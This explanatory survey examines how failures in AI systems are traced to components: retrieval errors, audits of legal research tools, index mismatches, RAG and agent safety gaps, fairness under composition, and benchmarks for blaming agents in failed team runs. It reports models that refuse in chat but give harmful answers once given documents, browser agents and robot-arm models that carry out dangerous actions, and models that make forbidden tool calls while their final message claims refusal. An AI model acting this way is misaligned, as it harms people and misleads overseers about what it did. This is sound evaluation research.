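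Which component gets the blame depends partly on the order of the checks. Suppose the search returns the wrong handbook and the language model invents a number that isn't in it. Leung and colleagues' program would never attribute this error to the language model, because the model lacked the text it needed. Butler and Butler first check whether the passages support the answer, so they would count it as a hallucination by the model. They still conclude that poor searches trigger many hallucinations, because the better embedding model reduced them. Comparing "retrieval error" rates from two studies therefore requires knowing which check each study applied first.

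Even imperfect labels can help with repairs. On one English question set, Leung and colleagues' program assigned 239 errors to splitting, 262 to search, 59 to reranking and 272 to the language model. After the researchers changed the splitting to follow sentences and passed more chunks to the model, total errors fell from 832 to 534. Errors assigned to the model rose from 272 to 288, perhaps because some questions that had failed in the search now failed in the model.

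Many newer systems let the language model write its own search queries and search several times, which makes it harder to tell which component caused a failure. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) therefore separates good queries that find nothing useful from misguided queries, which look like search failures but come from the model's reasoning. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributed 32.5% of errors in another system to retrieval, 31.0% to generation and 36.5% to the logic that decides what to search for and when to stop.

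Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested such diagnoses in *When Failures Propagate* by planting a fault at a known search step and letting the system continue. A method that checked whether the retrieved text covered the needed evidence found 91% of the faults planted in the first step and none of those planted in the second or third. It looked accurate at the first step only because it attributed 96% of all failures to that step.

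### Legal research tools seen from outside

People outside the company that built a system usually can't plant faults in it or replace its parts. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) worked within these limits when they audited three commercial legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*. Of their 202 legal questions, they wrote or adapted 162 and copied 40 from existing test collections. They registered the questions in advance, pasted them into each product and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

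The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the auditors could compare them with the answers. When Lexis+ AI was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term, which suggests that the retriever was at fault. Westlaw's tool described a court as recognising players' property rights in an online game, but the passage it cited only reported what the defendant had announced. In that case the retriever had found the right text and the language model misinterpreted it.

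The table shows how often each cause contributed to a tool's hallucinations. One answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor search contributed to a hallucination on nearly the same share of all questions for Lexis+ AI (about 8%) and Westlaw (about 7%). Reasoning errors contributed on about 5% of questions for Lexis+ AI and about 20% for Westlaw, so Westlaw's higher failure rate came mainly from how its model used the retrieved text. Lexis+ AI seems to have the worst search in the earlier figures because those are shares of each tool's own failures.

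The second row of the table can't be assigned to either component. Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. The auditors could see which document the tool had retrieved but not which excerpt the model received, so they couldn't tell whether the excerpt lacked the key information or the model failed to use it. The findings about causes for Lexis+ AI are also based on only about 34 answers. A second reviewer agreed with 85.4% of the labels marking answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, but the audit doesn't report agreement on the causes.

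A real citation can support a false answer. In an early trial question, Lexis+ AI described an abortion standard using a case that was still good law, but the Supreme Court had overturned that standard in 2022. Checking the answer only against the retrieved text doesn't show lawyers whether a source still applies.

The audit's first version didn't include Westlaw's research tool, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) criticised its comparison of Lexis+ AI with the more limited Practical Law product. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had refused the auditors access three times but granted it after they published. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the error rates seem to describe older versions of the products, but the method is still useful wherever a product shows its sources.

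### The rebuilt index

Operators can see much more than outside auditors but may still measure the wrong things. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a document assistant whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59 over eleven days before anybody noticed. An index rebuild had changed how the system normalised its vectors. 40% of the retrieved documents were then irrelevant, and the language model wrote confident wrong answers from them. Every component check passed. Paul and Nandy conclude that no component was broken and that the failure existed only in the relationship between components.

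The checks, however, covered response times, error rates and uptime, so they showed that the retriever was running but not that it found the right documents. Testing the retriever on a few dozen stored questions with their correct passages would probably have revealed the problem on the first day. The retriever was at fault if the index counts as part of it.

In the retriever, the rebuilt index and the program that turns questions into vectors may have been mismatched, even though each could have worked correctly with a matching counterpart. Restoring the old index would probably have fixed the problem, and adapting the program to the new index might have too. The language model was a less likely cause. A more cautious model could have prevented some of the harm by declining to answer, but it couldn't have supplied the missing information. The most useful finding for the operator is that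 the rebuild caused the failure and nobody tested the search afterwards.

The technical explanation is incomplete. Paul and Nandy report a shift in cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a document vector d is:

cosine similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Normalising usually means scaling a vector to length 1, which can't change the result because the formula already divides by the lengths. Scaling can change a ranking based on the plain dot product, q · d. For the question (1, 0), the dot product ranks the document (3, 4) above (0.9, 0.1), with scores of 3 and 0.9. After scaling, the scores are 0.6 and 0.99, and the order reverses. The system may have used dot products, or "normalisation" may have meant something else, but the paper doesn't explain.

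It also doesn't give the share of irrelevant documents before the rebuild, so the 40% figure doesn't show how much the search got worse. In Ru and colleagues' tests, between 38% and 48% of retrieved chunks contained none of the correct answer's claims, even though nothing had broken.

Another incident in the same paper is a clearer example of components that work individually but fail together. A scheduled job rebuilt an index with a new embedding model, but the system kept using the old one to turn questions into vectors. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and nine days passed before a user complained. Neither embedding model was defective, so both could have passed their own tests, and only a test that used them together would have revealed the problem.

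### How far to trust the 150 incidents

The case of the mismatched embedding models comes from the paper's collection of 150 incidents, 97 from the public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Paul and Nandy assign 25.3% of the incidents to retrieval, the largest of five categories. They also find that 51% involved output that got worse while the health checks passed. On average, operators took 4.2 days to detect these silent failures and 12 minutes to detect crashes.

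The percentages are weak evidence about AI systems in general. Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause, so failures that nobody noticed or explained are missing. The company reports come from a few organisations. Two researchers labelled the incidents and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. They also sorted each failure by the boundary between components where it began. The conclusion on Paul and Nandy's slides, that these systems fail between components and not within them, therefore partly follows from how the failures were sorted.

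At least one incident can't have happened as described. A confidence threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when it was passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, which made an equality check fail and lost 23% of results. Both languages normally store these two values as the same number, so the check would have passed.

The paper and the slides also differ on the proposed remedies. In the paper, 40% is the largest share of failure types that any single remedy addresses, while in the slides it is the most that any single remedy shortens recovery time. The paper describes experiments on one purpose-built system, whereas the slides refer to "matched incident cohorts". The eleven-day case appears only as an opening story, with no named system or source and no indication of whether it is one of the 150. The collection is useful as a list of possible failures,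 and the mismatched embedding models are a plausible example, but its percentages are not a sound basis for deciding which component to test first.

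## Harm from components that each pass their own tests

The two mismatched embedding models in Paul and Nandy's collection each worked on their own, but the search that combined them did not. Safety and fairness can fail in the same way. A language model may refuse dangerous requests in all its developer's tests, then answer them once an engineer connects it to a document search or a web browser. Two hiring programs may each treat similar applicants alike while the hiring process as a whole does not. Every component in these cases has passed its own test, so the question "which component caused it?" may not have an answer.

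### Harmless documents and harmful answers

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models are safer when they answer from documents, which a company can screen for dangerous material, than when they answer from memory. The test used eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions that a model should refuse in any setting. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with instructions to use only five paragraphs that a keyword search had found in Wikipedia. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were unsafe.

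Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when given documents. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% (about 17 answers) to 9.2% (about 510). Its unsafe answers fell into 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them.

The search rarely retrieved harmful text, which would have been the obvious explanation for the unsafe answers. When An and colleagues had two models check the retrieved paragraphs, only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful one. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

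| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents made every model much less safe, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when it was given harmless documents. In some of these answers the model misused harmless information, for example by turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on escaping the police. In others it added dangerous information that wasn't in the documents and that it would have refused to give if asked directly. An and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse questions asked without documents and that this training doesn't carry over to summarising sources. Even a single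 document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

Gemma-7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at the task. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, while no other model refused more than 5%. Replacing it with a better reader might therefore produce harmful answers more often, much as correcting the captioning system's detector could make the caption worse.

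Some of the "harmless" documents in the table may have contained harmful material, because a paragraph counted as harmful only if both checking models agreed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled the documents more tightly in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They gave five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random documents. The document with the answer produced the most unsafe answers in every model. With documents that were only on the same topic, three models were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Random documents gave the safest results, partly because the models replied that the documents didn't contain the answer. Adding text and telling the model to use it is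 therefore not enough to cause the problem. Part of the rise that An and colleagues measured probably came from paragraphs that held useful pieces of an answer, and the effect of truly harmless documents seems to depend on the model.

For Llama-3-8B, the replacement test points to both the documents and the model. Removing the documents brings the unsafe share back to 0.3%, and keeping them but switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers it to about 1%. Either change prevents most of the harm, but removing the documents defeats the purpose of a document assistant.

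The chat test can also overstate the risk. An and colleagues developed attack prompts that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions without documents, but most of these prompts failed once the model had documents.

### Refusing in chat and acting as an agent

The gap can be much larger when a model acts instead of answering. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful requests in two versions, one for a chatbot and one for a browser agent, with the details needed to carry out the request. GPT-4o attempted 12% of them as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The researchers tested two possible causes separately. Putting a long web page before the chat request made a difference only for Gemini, and giving the models tools without the rest of the agent left them about as safe as the chatbots.

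In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by building a browser agent around GPT-4o piece by piece. One piece copies the user's goal into the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from the developer. Another makes the model choose its actions one step at a time. They ran ten harmful requests three times with each setup, and the table shows how many of those 30 runs did not end in a refusal.

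| | Goal only in the user's message | Goal also in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 2 |
| One action at a time | 0 | 8 |

Choosing actions one at a time had no effect by itself, and moving the goal accounted for 2 failures. Together they produced 8, so 6 of the 8 came from the interaction. The Shapley value would assign 5 failures to moving the goal and 3 to the step-by-step actions, which hides that the step-by-step actions did no harm unless the goal was also moved. Adding a running record of pages and past actions raised the number to 14. This is the clearest sign in these studies of an interaction between parts of a scaffold, but with only ten requests, a difference of six runs could be chance.

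The parts of an agent setup that affect refusals may differ between models. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested requests from *AgentHarm* (2024), a collection of harmful agent tasks, while changing the setting in stages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in chat and 96% with agent-style instructions. It refused 40% when it could also see the relevant tools but was told to reply in prose, and 10% when told to use the tools. Across eight open models, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between chat and tool use. Agent-style instructions alone had no consistent effect, but seeing the tools lowered refusals in every model, unlike in the tests by Kumar and colleagues.

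The models still recognised harm. Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the models' internal activity, but with tools present it took a stronger signal of harm to produce a refusal. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found that in five open models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. They then ran what amounts to a replacement test inside the network, resetting an internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model no longer called any tool. The loss of this signal therefore explains only part of the failure.

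In both studies the chat and tool versions also differ in wording, and Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to score chat but a program to check for tool calls. Some of the measured gap may come from these differences. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, avoided this problem by comparing words and actions within the same run. All six models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 runs, all of which a tester reading only the final message would have recorded as safe.

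Newer models still have the gap, at least when they control robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on five tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions but only 19% when they moved a simulated robot arm using camera images. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of the tasks on the physical robot.

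To test whether the models were failing to see what was in front of the robot, Sun and colleagues gave them a list of the objects on the table. The refusal rate in simulation was 18%, about the same as without the list. The idea of controlling a robot did not make the models careless either, because they refused 84% of requests when told that they controlled one and asked only for a plan. Poor vision still explains some individual trials. For example, GPT-6 Sol never recognised a baby doll as a doll. But in 21 of 22 trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix, and in 18 of those 21 it tried to pour them together. The study has only five tasks with one wording each, so the overall percentages could change a lot with other tasks.

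Whether the model or the scaffold caused an agent's failure can depend on which model the agent uses. Gupta and colleagues compared a neutral system prompt with one that included safety reminders. With the reminders, the share of refused requests that still led to an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Changing the scaffold nearly solved the problem for Gemma, but an engineer using Qwen would have needed another model or a separate check on its actions.

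### Two fair classifiers in an unfair system

Fairness can be lost in combination even when every component behaves exactly as specified. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not necessarily form a fair system, and that seemingly unfair ones can form a fair system. They worked mainly with individual fairness, a definition that Dwork and four colleagues had proposed in 2011. It requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that for every two people x and y:

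|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

P(x) is the probability that person x gets a yes, and d(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much x and y differ in ways that matter for the decision. Somebody has to choose these distances, and people may disagree about them.

Suppose Anna and Ben apply for a job and their distance is 0.1. A program that screens CVs passes Anna with a probability of 0.9 and Ben with 0.8. A second program, which scores interviews, has the same probabilities. Both programs are fair, since neither gap exceeds 0.1. An applicant has to pass both, and the two programs make their random choices independently:

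Anna: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Ben: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

The gap is now 0.17, so the hiring process is unfair. Changing either program would fix it. If the CV screen passed each applicant with a probability of 0.85, their overall chances would be 0.765 and 0.68, a gap of 0.085, and the same change to the interview program would have the same effect. Both programs are therefore at fault under the replacement test, although neither broke the rule.

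Blaming an unfair component can also be a mistake. Suppose the CV screen passes Anna with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.6, while the interview program does the reverse. Both components are unfair, but each applicant has a 0.54 chance of getting the job. If an auditor repaired only the CV screen, so that it passed both applicants with probability 0.75, Anna's chance would fall to 0.45 and Ben's would rise to 0.675.

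Dwork and Ilvento also found that group-based definitions of fairness can give misleading signals. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take two tests, and each test passes 50 men and 50 women. If the same 50 men pass both tests, but the 50 women who pass the first all fail the second, then 50 men and no women get through. Checking the second test's results for everybody would miss this disparity, but checking them only for people who passed the first would reveal it.

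Rankings are harder still because each person's result depends on the results of others, as *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) points out. Suppose a company hires Anna and Ben, who are equally good, and later promotes the best person in each team. If it puts Anna with weaker colleagues and Ben with stronger ones, she will get promoted and he won't, although hiring was fair and each team promoted its best member. Random team assignments would give them the same chance of promotion. A recommendation system has a similar structure when one program picks a few hundred articles and another ranks them, since an article's rank depends on which others were picked. The paper also describes work by Bower and colleagues that evaluates group fairness at the end of a series of decisions. This evaluation would catch both the lopsided tests and the team assignments that favour one group.

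### Blaming the interaction or the last safeguard

One could argue that the interaction is the cause and that naming a single component obscures this. In Chiang and colleagues' agent, choosing actions one at a time made no difference with one set of instructions but apparently made a large difference with another, so neither blaming nor clearing that component would be right for both setups. Naming the component and the instructions together is accurate, and it is useful because separating the two might be enough to prevent the harm.

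The reply is that nobody can retrain or recall an interaction, so somebody has to change a component, and the last one able to prevent the harm is a natural choice. In the document assistant that is the language model, or any filter on its answers. In an agent it is the code that carries out the tool call. Such a safeguard can work even if nobody understands how the other parts combined to produce the harmful request. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a program that checks each tool call and blocks forbidden ones. The models attempted forbidden calls just as often with it running, but all six leaked less private information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results with documents also suggest that it isn't unreasonable to expect a model to keep refusing.

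But the last component may not have the information it needs. Kumar and colleagues tested some tasks made up of individually harmless clicks, such as repeated attempts to log in to somebody's account. A check that examines only one click at a time would miss them. The interview program has no information about how the CV screen treated Anna and Ben. The rule also makes blame depend on the order of the components. If a company adds a filter after the model, every harmful answer that gets through becomes the filter's fault, even though the model is as unsafe as before. A model's supplier could escape blame by telling customers to install a filter.

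The interaction view explains what happened better than the last-safeguard rule, which is mainly good advice about where to put a check. Neither settles who is responsible. Responsibility often fits best with the organisation that joined the parts, because it chose the combination and could have tested it before anybody used it. Kumar and colleagues similarly argue that agent developers share the work of making agents safe with model developers and policymakers, since agent developers are closer to the application. An agent developer usually can't retrain the model, but one who had measured Qwen3-14B's 39% could have denied it access to patient records.

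### When component guarantees add up

A guarantee about a component carries over to the system if it covers every input that the other components can send. For a document assistant, "this model refuses harmful questions" is too narrow. The guarantee would have to be "this model refuses harmful questions whatever documents come with them", which would hold with any search program. No tester can try every document, but testers can in practice run the model on passages that the real search program returns from the real collection, which is already most of an end-to-end test.

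If a system can fail only when one of its components fails, its failure rate is at most the sum of theirs. Suppose that, inside the running assistant, the search breaks its specification on at most 2% of questions and the model breaks its own on at most 1%. The assistant then fails on at most 3% of questions, whether or not the two kinds of failure tend to occur together. This bound would not have covered Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers if the specifications had required only harmless, relevant passages from the search and refusals in chat from the model, because both components could have met them while the assistant gave harmful answers.

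Multiplying filters' failure rates works only if their failures are unrelated. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful answers would then together miss 1 in 10,000, but if they miss the same answers, the second filter adds nothing. Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend safeguards at several points, including the document collection, the user's request, the retrieved passages and the answer. Their results also show that average miss rates are a poor basis for estimating the combined rate. Of the answers to questions about fraud, the safety judges WildGuard and ShieldGemma flagged 16.2% and 0.2% respectively, so adding ShieldGemma as a second filter would do almost nothing against fraud.

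For individual fairness, the allowances add up. Suppose Anna passes the first stage with probability A₁ and, if she gets through, the second with probability A₂, while Ben's probabilities are B₁ and B₂. The difference between their overall chances is:

A₁A₂ − B₁B₂ = A₁(A₂ − B₂) + B₂(A₁ − B₁)

No probability is greater than 1, so the overall gap can't exceed the sum of the gaps at the two stages. A company that wants a total gap of at most 0.1 can therefore allow each stage a gap of 0.05. If each stage passes Anna with a probability of 0.9 and Ben with 0.85, their overall chances are 0.81 and 0.7225, a gap of 0.0875. The second program has to keep its gap within its limit for applicants who have passed the first, and somebody has to divide the total between the two suppliers before they build their programs. This method assumes that each applicant's probabilities don't depend on who else applies,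 so it doesn't cover rankings or the promotion of the best person in a team.

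## Reading the logs of failed agent teams

In an agent team, several language models take different roles, such as planning, browsing the web or checking results, and pass messages to each other. When the team gives a wrong answer, the developer has the trace but rarely has correct outputs to substitute for each agent's messages. The trace may run to dozens of steps and takes a long time to read, so researchers have tried having a language model read it and find the faulty step. To test how well the model does this, they need failed runs in which someone has already identified that step, and identifying it has turned out to be difficult.

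### The decisive error

The best-known collection of such runs is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues published in 2025. Its labels mark each run's decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, let the run continue, and call the new run τ(i,t). The pair (i, t) is a candidate if:

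Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

The decisive error is the candidate with the smallest *t*, and the agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

Suppose a user asks how much an annual museum pass saves compared with four single tickets. The pass costs €50 and a ticket costs €18, so the right answer is €22, but the team answers €10.

| Step | Agent | Action | Answer if only this action is corrected |
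|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Notes the wrong closing day and asks for the two prices | Wrong |
| 2 | Web agent | Reports a ticket price of €15 from a 2023 page | Right |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out 4 × 15 − 50 = 10 | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the result despite the old page | Right |
| 5 | Planner | Answers €10 | Right |

Steps 2, 4 and 5 are all candidates. Step 2 is the earliest, so the web agent made the decisive error. The planner's slip in step 1 came before it but made no difference. The definition has to specify the earliest candidate because replacing a wrong final answer with the right one always produces a success, so the last step would qualify in almost every run, as step 5 does here.

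*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If the checker's job includes catching outdated sources, the team could still have recovered after step 2, so the decisive step is step 4. A developer using this definition would repair the checker, while one using Who&When's definition would repair the web agent. Both repairs are sensible, but a model that scores well on one benchmark could score badly on the other just because the two define the decisive step differently.

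### How experts labelled 184 failures

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, all on questions that take several steps to answer. The collection is less varied than the number of systems suggests. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for the question, and each team apparently counts as a system. The other 58 runs all come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team in which an orchestrator directs a web browsing agent, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal. The CaptainAgent logs have a median of 10 steps, compared with over 30 for Magentic-One.

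Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each labelling the runs, or roughly 25 minutes per run. They were still unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They worked from the logs without rerunning the systems, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened after a correction.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude read 88 of these runs in full, without the labels, and record where the fault first entered. In 37 runs, Claude chose an earlier step than the one the experts had labelled. The labels could still be right, because correcting the first fault might not have been enough to make the run succeed.

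When they searched the text of all the logs, they found a more serious problem. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter shut down the orchestrator, and the scaffold then output a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues report that in 21 of 25 such runs, the agent labelled as responsible is not the orchestrator. The labelled mistakes may well be real, but if the filter would have stopped the run anyway, correcting the mistake would not have led to success, so it was not the decisive error by the benchmark's definition. The search can't show how often this applies, because a corrected run would have contained different text and might not have triggered the filter.

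### Three ways to read a log

Who&When tested three ways of giving a log to a language model. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and identifies an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it receives one step at a time, and the search stops at the first step it identifies as the decisive error. In binary search, the model picks which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains, so a log of 32 steps takes five queries.

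Each method has an obvious weakness. The all-at-once model has to find one line in a long text. The step-by-step model would have to flag the €15 ticket price before seeing its consequences. In binary search, a model that picks the wrong half once can no longer find the right answer.

The main results reported in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because a team has only a few agents, each of which may act many times. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked best for finding the step.

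That ranking didn't hold on other logs. Chen and colleagues tested the same methods with GPT-4o on a new set of runs, most of them longer. The all-at-once method found the most steps (28.1%), followed by step by step (16.7%) and binary search (12.9%). They suspect that the step-by-step prompts grew too long for the model to use well. A model that could look up parts of the trace as needed did slightly better than all three, with 30.3%.

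*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) added repeated checking. One model proposes a fault and gives its reasons, other models assess both, and the process repeats. This method found the faulty step in over 50% of Who&When's short logs and over 20% of the long ones.

### Results from October 2026

Newer models do about as well without such a procedure. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted five commercial models directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The table shows how often each model named the right agent and the right step.

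| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

These percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of the collection. Opus 5 found the correct step in 10 of the 28 long logs, one fewer than the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5's true rate on long logs could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 54%. On the short logs, where it got 32 of 63 right, the range is 39% to 63%. The table therefore can't be used to rank the top models.

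The results do show progress since 2025. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give Who&When's original step accuracies as 25.5% on the short logs and 8.8% on the long ones, both below the ranges for Opus 5. Part of the gain could come from memorization, because the logs and labels have been public since 2025 and may be in the newer models' training data. Even so, the best model in the table missed the right step in 17 of the 28 long logs.

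Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open models. On the long logs, none of them found more than 3 of the 28 steps, while the commercial models found between 7 and 11, so capability seems to matter a good deal. The paper concludes that accuracy doesn't rise consistently with size or capability, which is true when the small models are compared with each other.

Zheng and colleagues mainly claim that small models contain more information about the failing step than they put into their answers. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity at the end of each step, to pick out the step labelled as the failure. With the model Qwen 7B, the probe found 47.6% of these steps in the short logs, while the best prompt found 14.3%. But the probe was trained on the benchmark's own labels, so it may have picked up the position, length or wording typical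 of a labelled step rather than why the run failed. They also altered the network so that the parts that attend most to the failing step had more influence on the answer. This raised Qwen 7B to 30.2% on the short logs, which is better evidence that the model can use some of this information, although they also used the labels to choose those parts.

### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When's logs consist mainly of what the agents wrote and don't record exactly what each agent received. In the museum log, the checker approved a price from 2023, but it may have received only the price and not the date of the page. If so, it couldn't have caught the error, and the fault lies with the web agent or with the code that passes messages between them. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

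Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the inputs included: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. To measure how much the extra information helped, they removed it piece by piece and each time had GPT-4o identify the agent and step that caused the failure.

| What the model could look up | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
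| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The inputs to each model matter most for finding the step that caused the failure, so developers should log the full text sent to each model as well as its reply. In these tests, GPT-4o also received the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results. Without this information, its step accuracy with the full trace fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. The lower figure is more realistic for a question that nobody has answered yet.

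Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, the model found only 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run but 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan can look reasonable until something fails because of it, whereas a late mistake often appears next to an error message or a contradiction. Early mistakes also seem to be common. In the runs Claude read for Wang and colleagues, the mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the end, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

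Experts also disagree about the step. Chen and colleagues had three people with experience of building agent teams label the runs, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The experts reached 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before they discussed the difficult cases and settled on one label for each run. According to the paper, the three also divided the runs evenly among themselves, so it's unclear how many runs these values cover.

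Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because many failed runs contain several mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif counted the marked errors in TRAIL, another collection of agent traces, and found more than one in 81% of its 143 traces, with an average of four. A benchmark that accepts only one step will mark some defensible answers as wrong, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

### Naming the last step without reading the log

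A rule that ignores the log can also score high. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve simulated airline or shop customers in a test called τ-bench. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Given the same runs, GPT-4o did worse on all three sets.

The last-step rule works because of how the researchers defined the labels. In most of these failures, the agent stopped too early or passed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Since no action had ruled out success, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that, according to a replay, made success impossible, and the rule did little better than chance on failures of that sort.

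GPT-4o tended to name an earlier root cause, which counted as an error even though a developer might find it more useful than the point of giving up. Naagarajan and Streif also tested Mistral-Small-24B on one airline set. It scored 41% at first and 85% after they explained that the decisive step in such cases is the point of giving up, so most of its errors had come from using a different definition of the decisive step.

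They propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

The rules they consider are always naming the first, middle or last step. On Who&When, the best rule for short logs is naming the first step, which is right for about 16% of them, and the best for long logs is naming the last, which is right for about 12%. If those rates also hold for the runs that Zheng and colleagues used, Opus 5 has a lift of about 35 points on short logs and 24 on long ones, so position can't explain its scores. The 2025 result on the long logs, 8.8%, was lower than the 12% from always naming the last step.

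### Planted errors and the marks they leave

Expert labels are slow to produce and often uncertain. An alternative is to cause the failure deliberately, so that its cause is known from the start. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark released in 2026, takes a successful run, replays it exactly up to some step, injects one error there and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains an attribution method on these data, the benchmark keeps only the runs that the injected error caused to fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with 18 types of error.

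These labels have a firmer causal basis than an expert's opinion, because each run has a successful version. But there is only one such version, and agents don't always act the same way twice, so some of the runs might have failed from that point even without the injected error.

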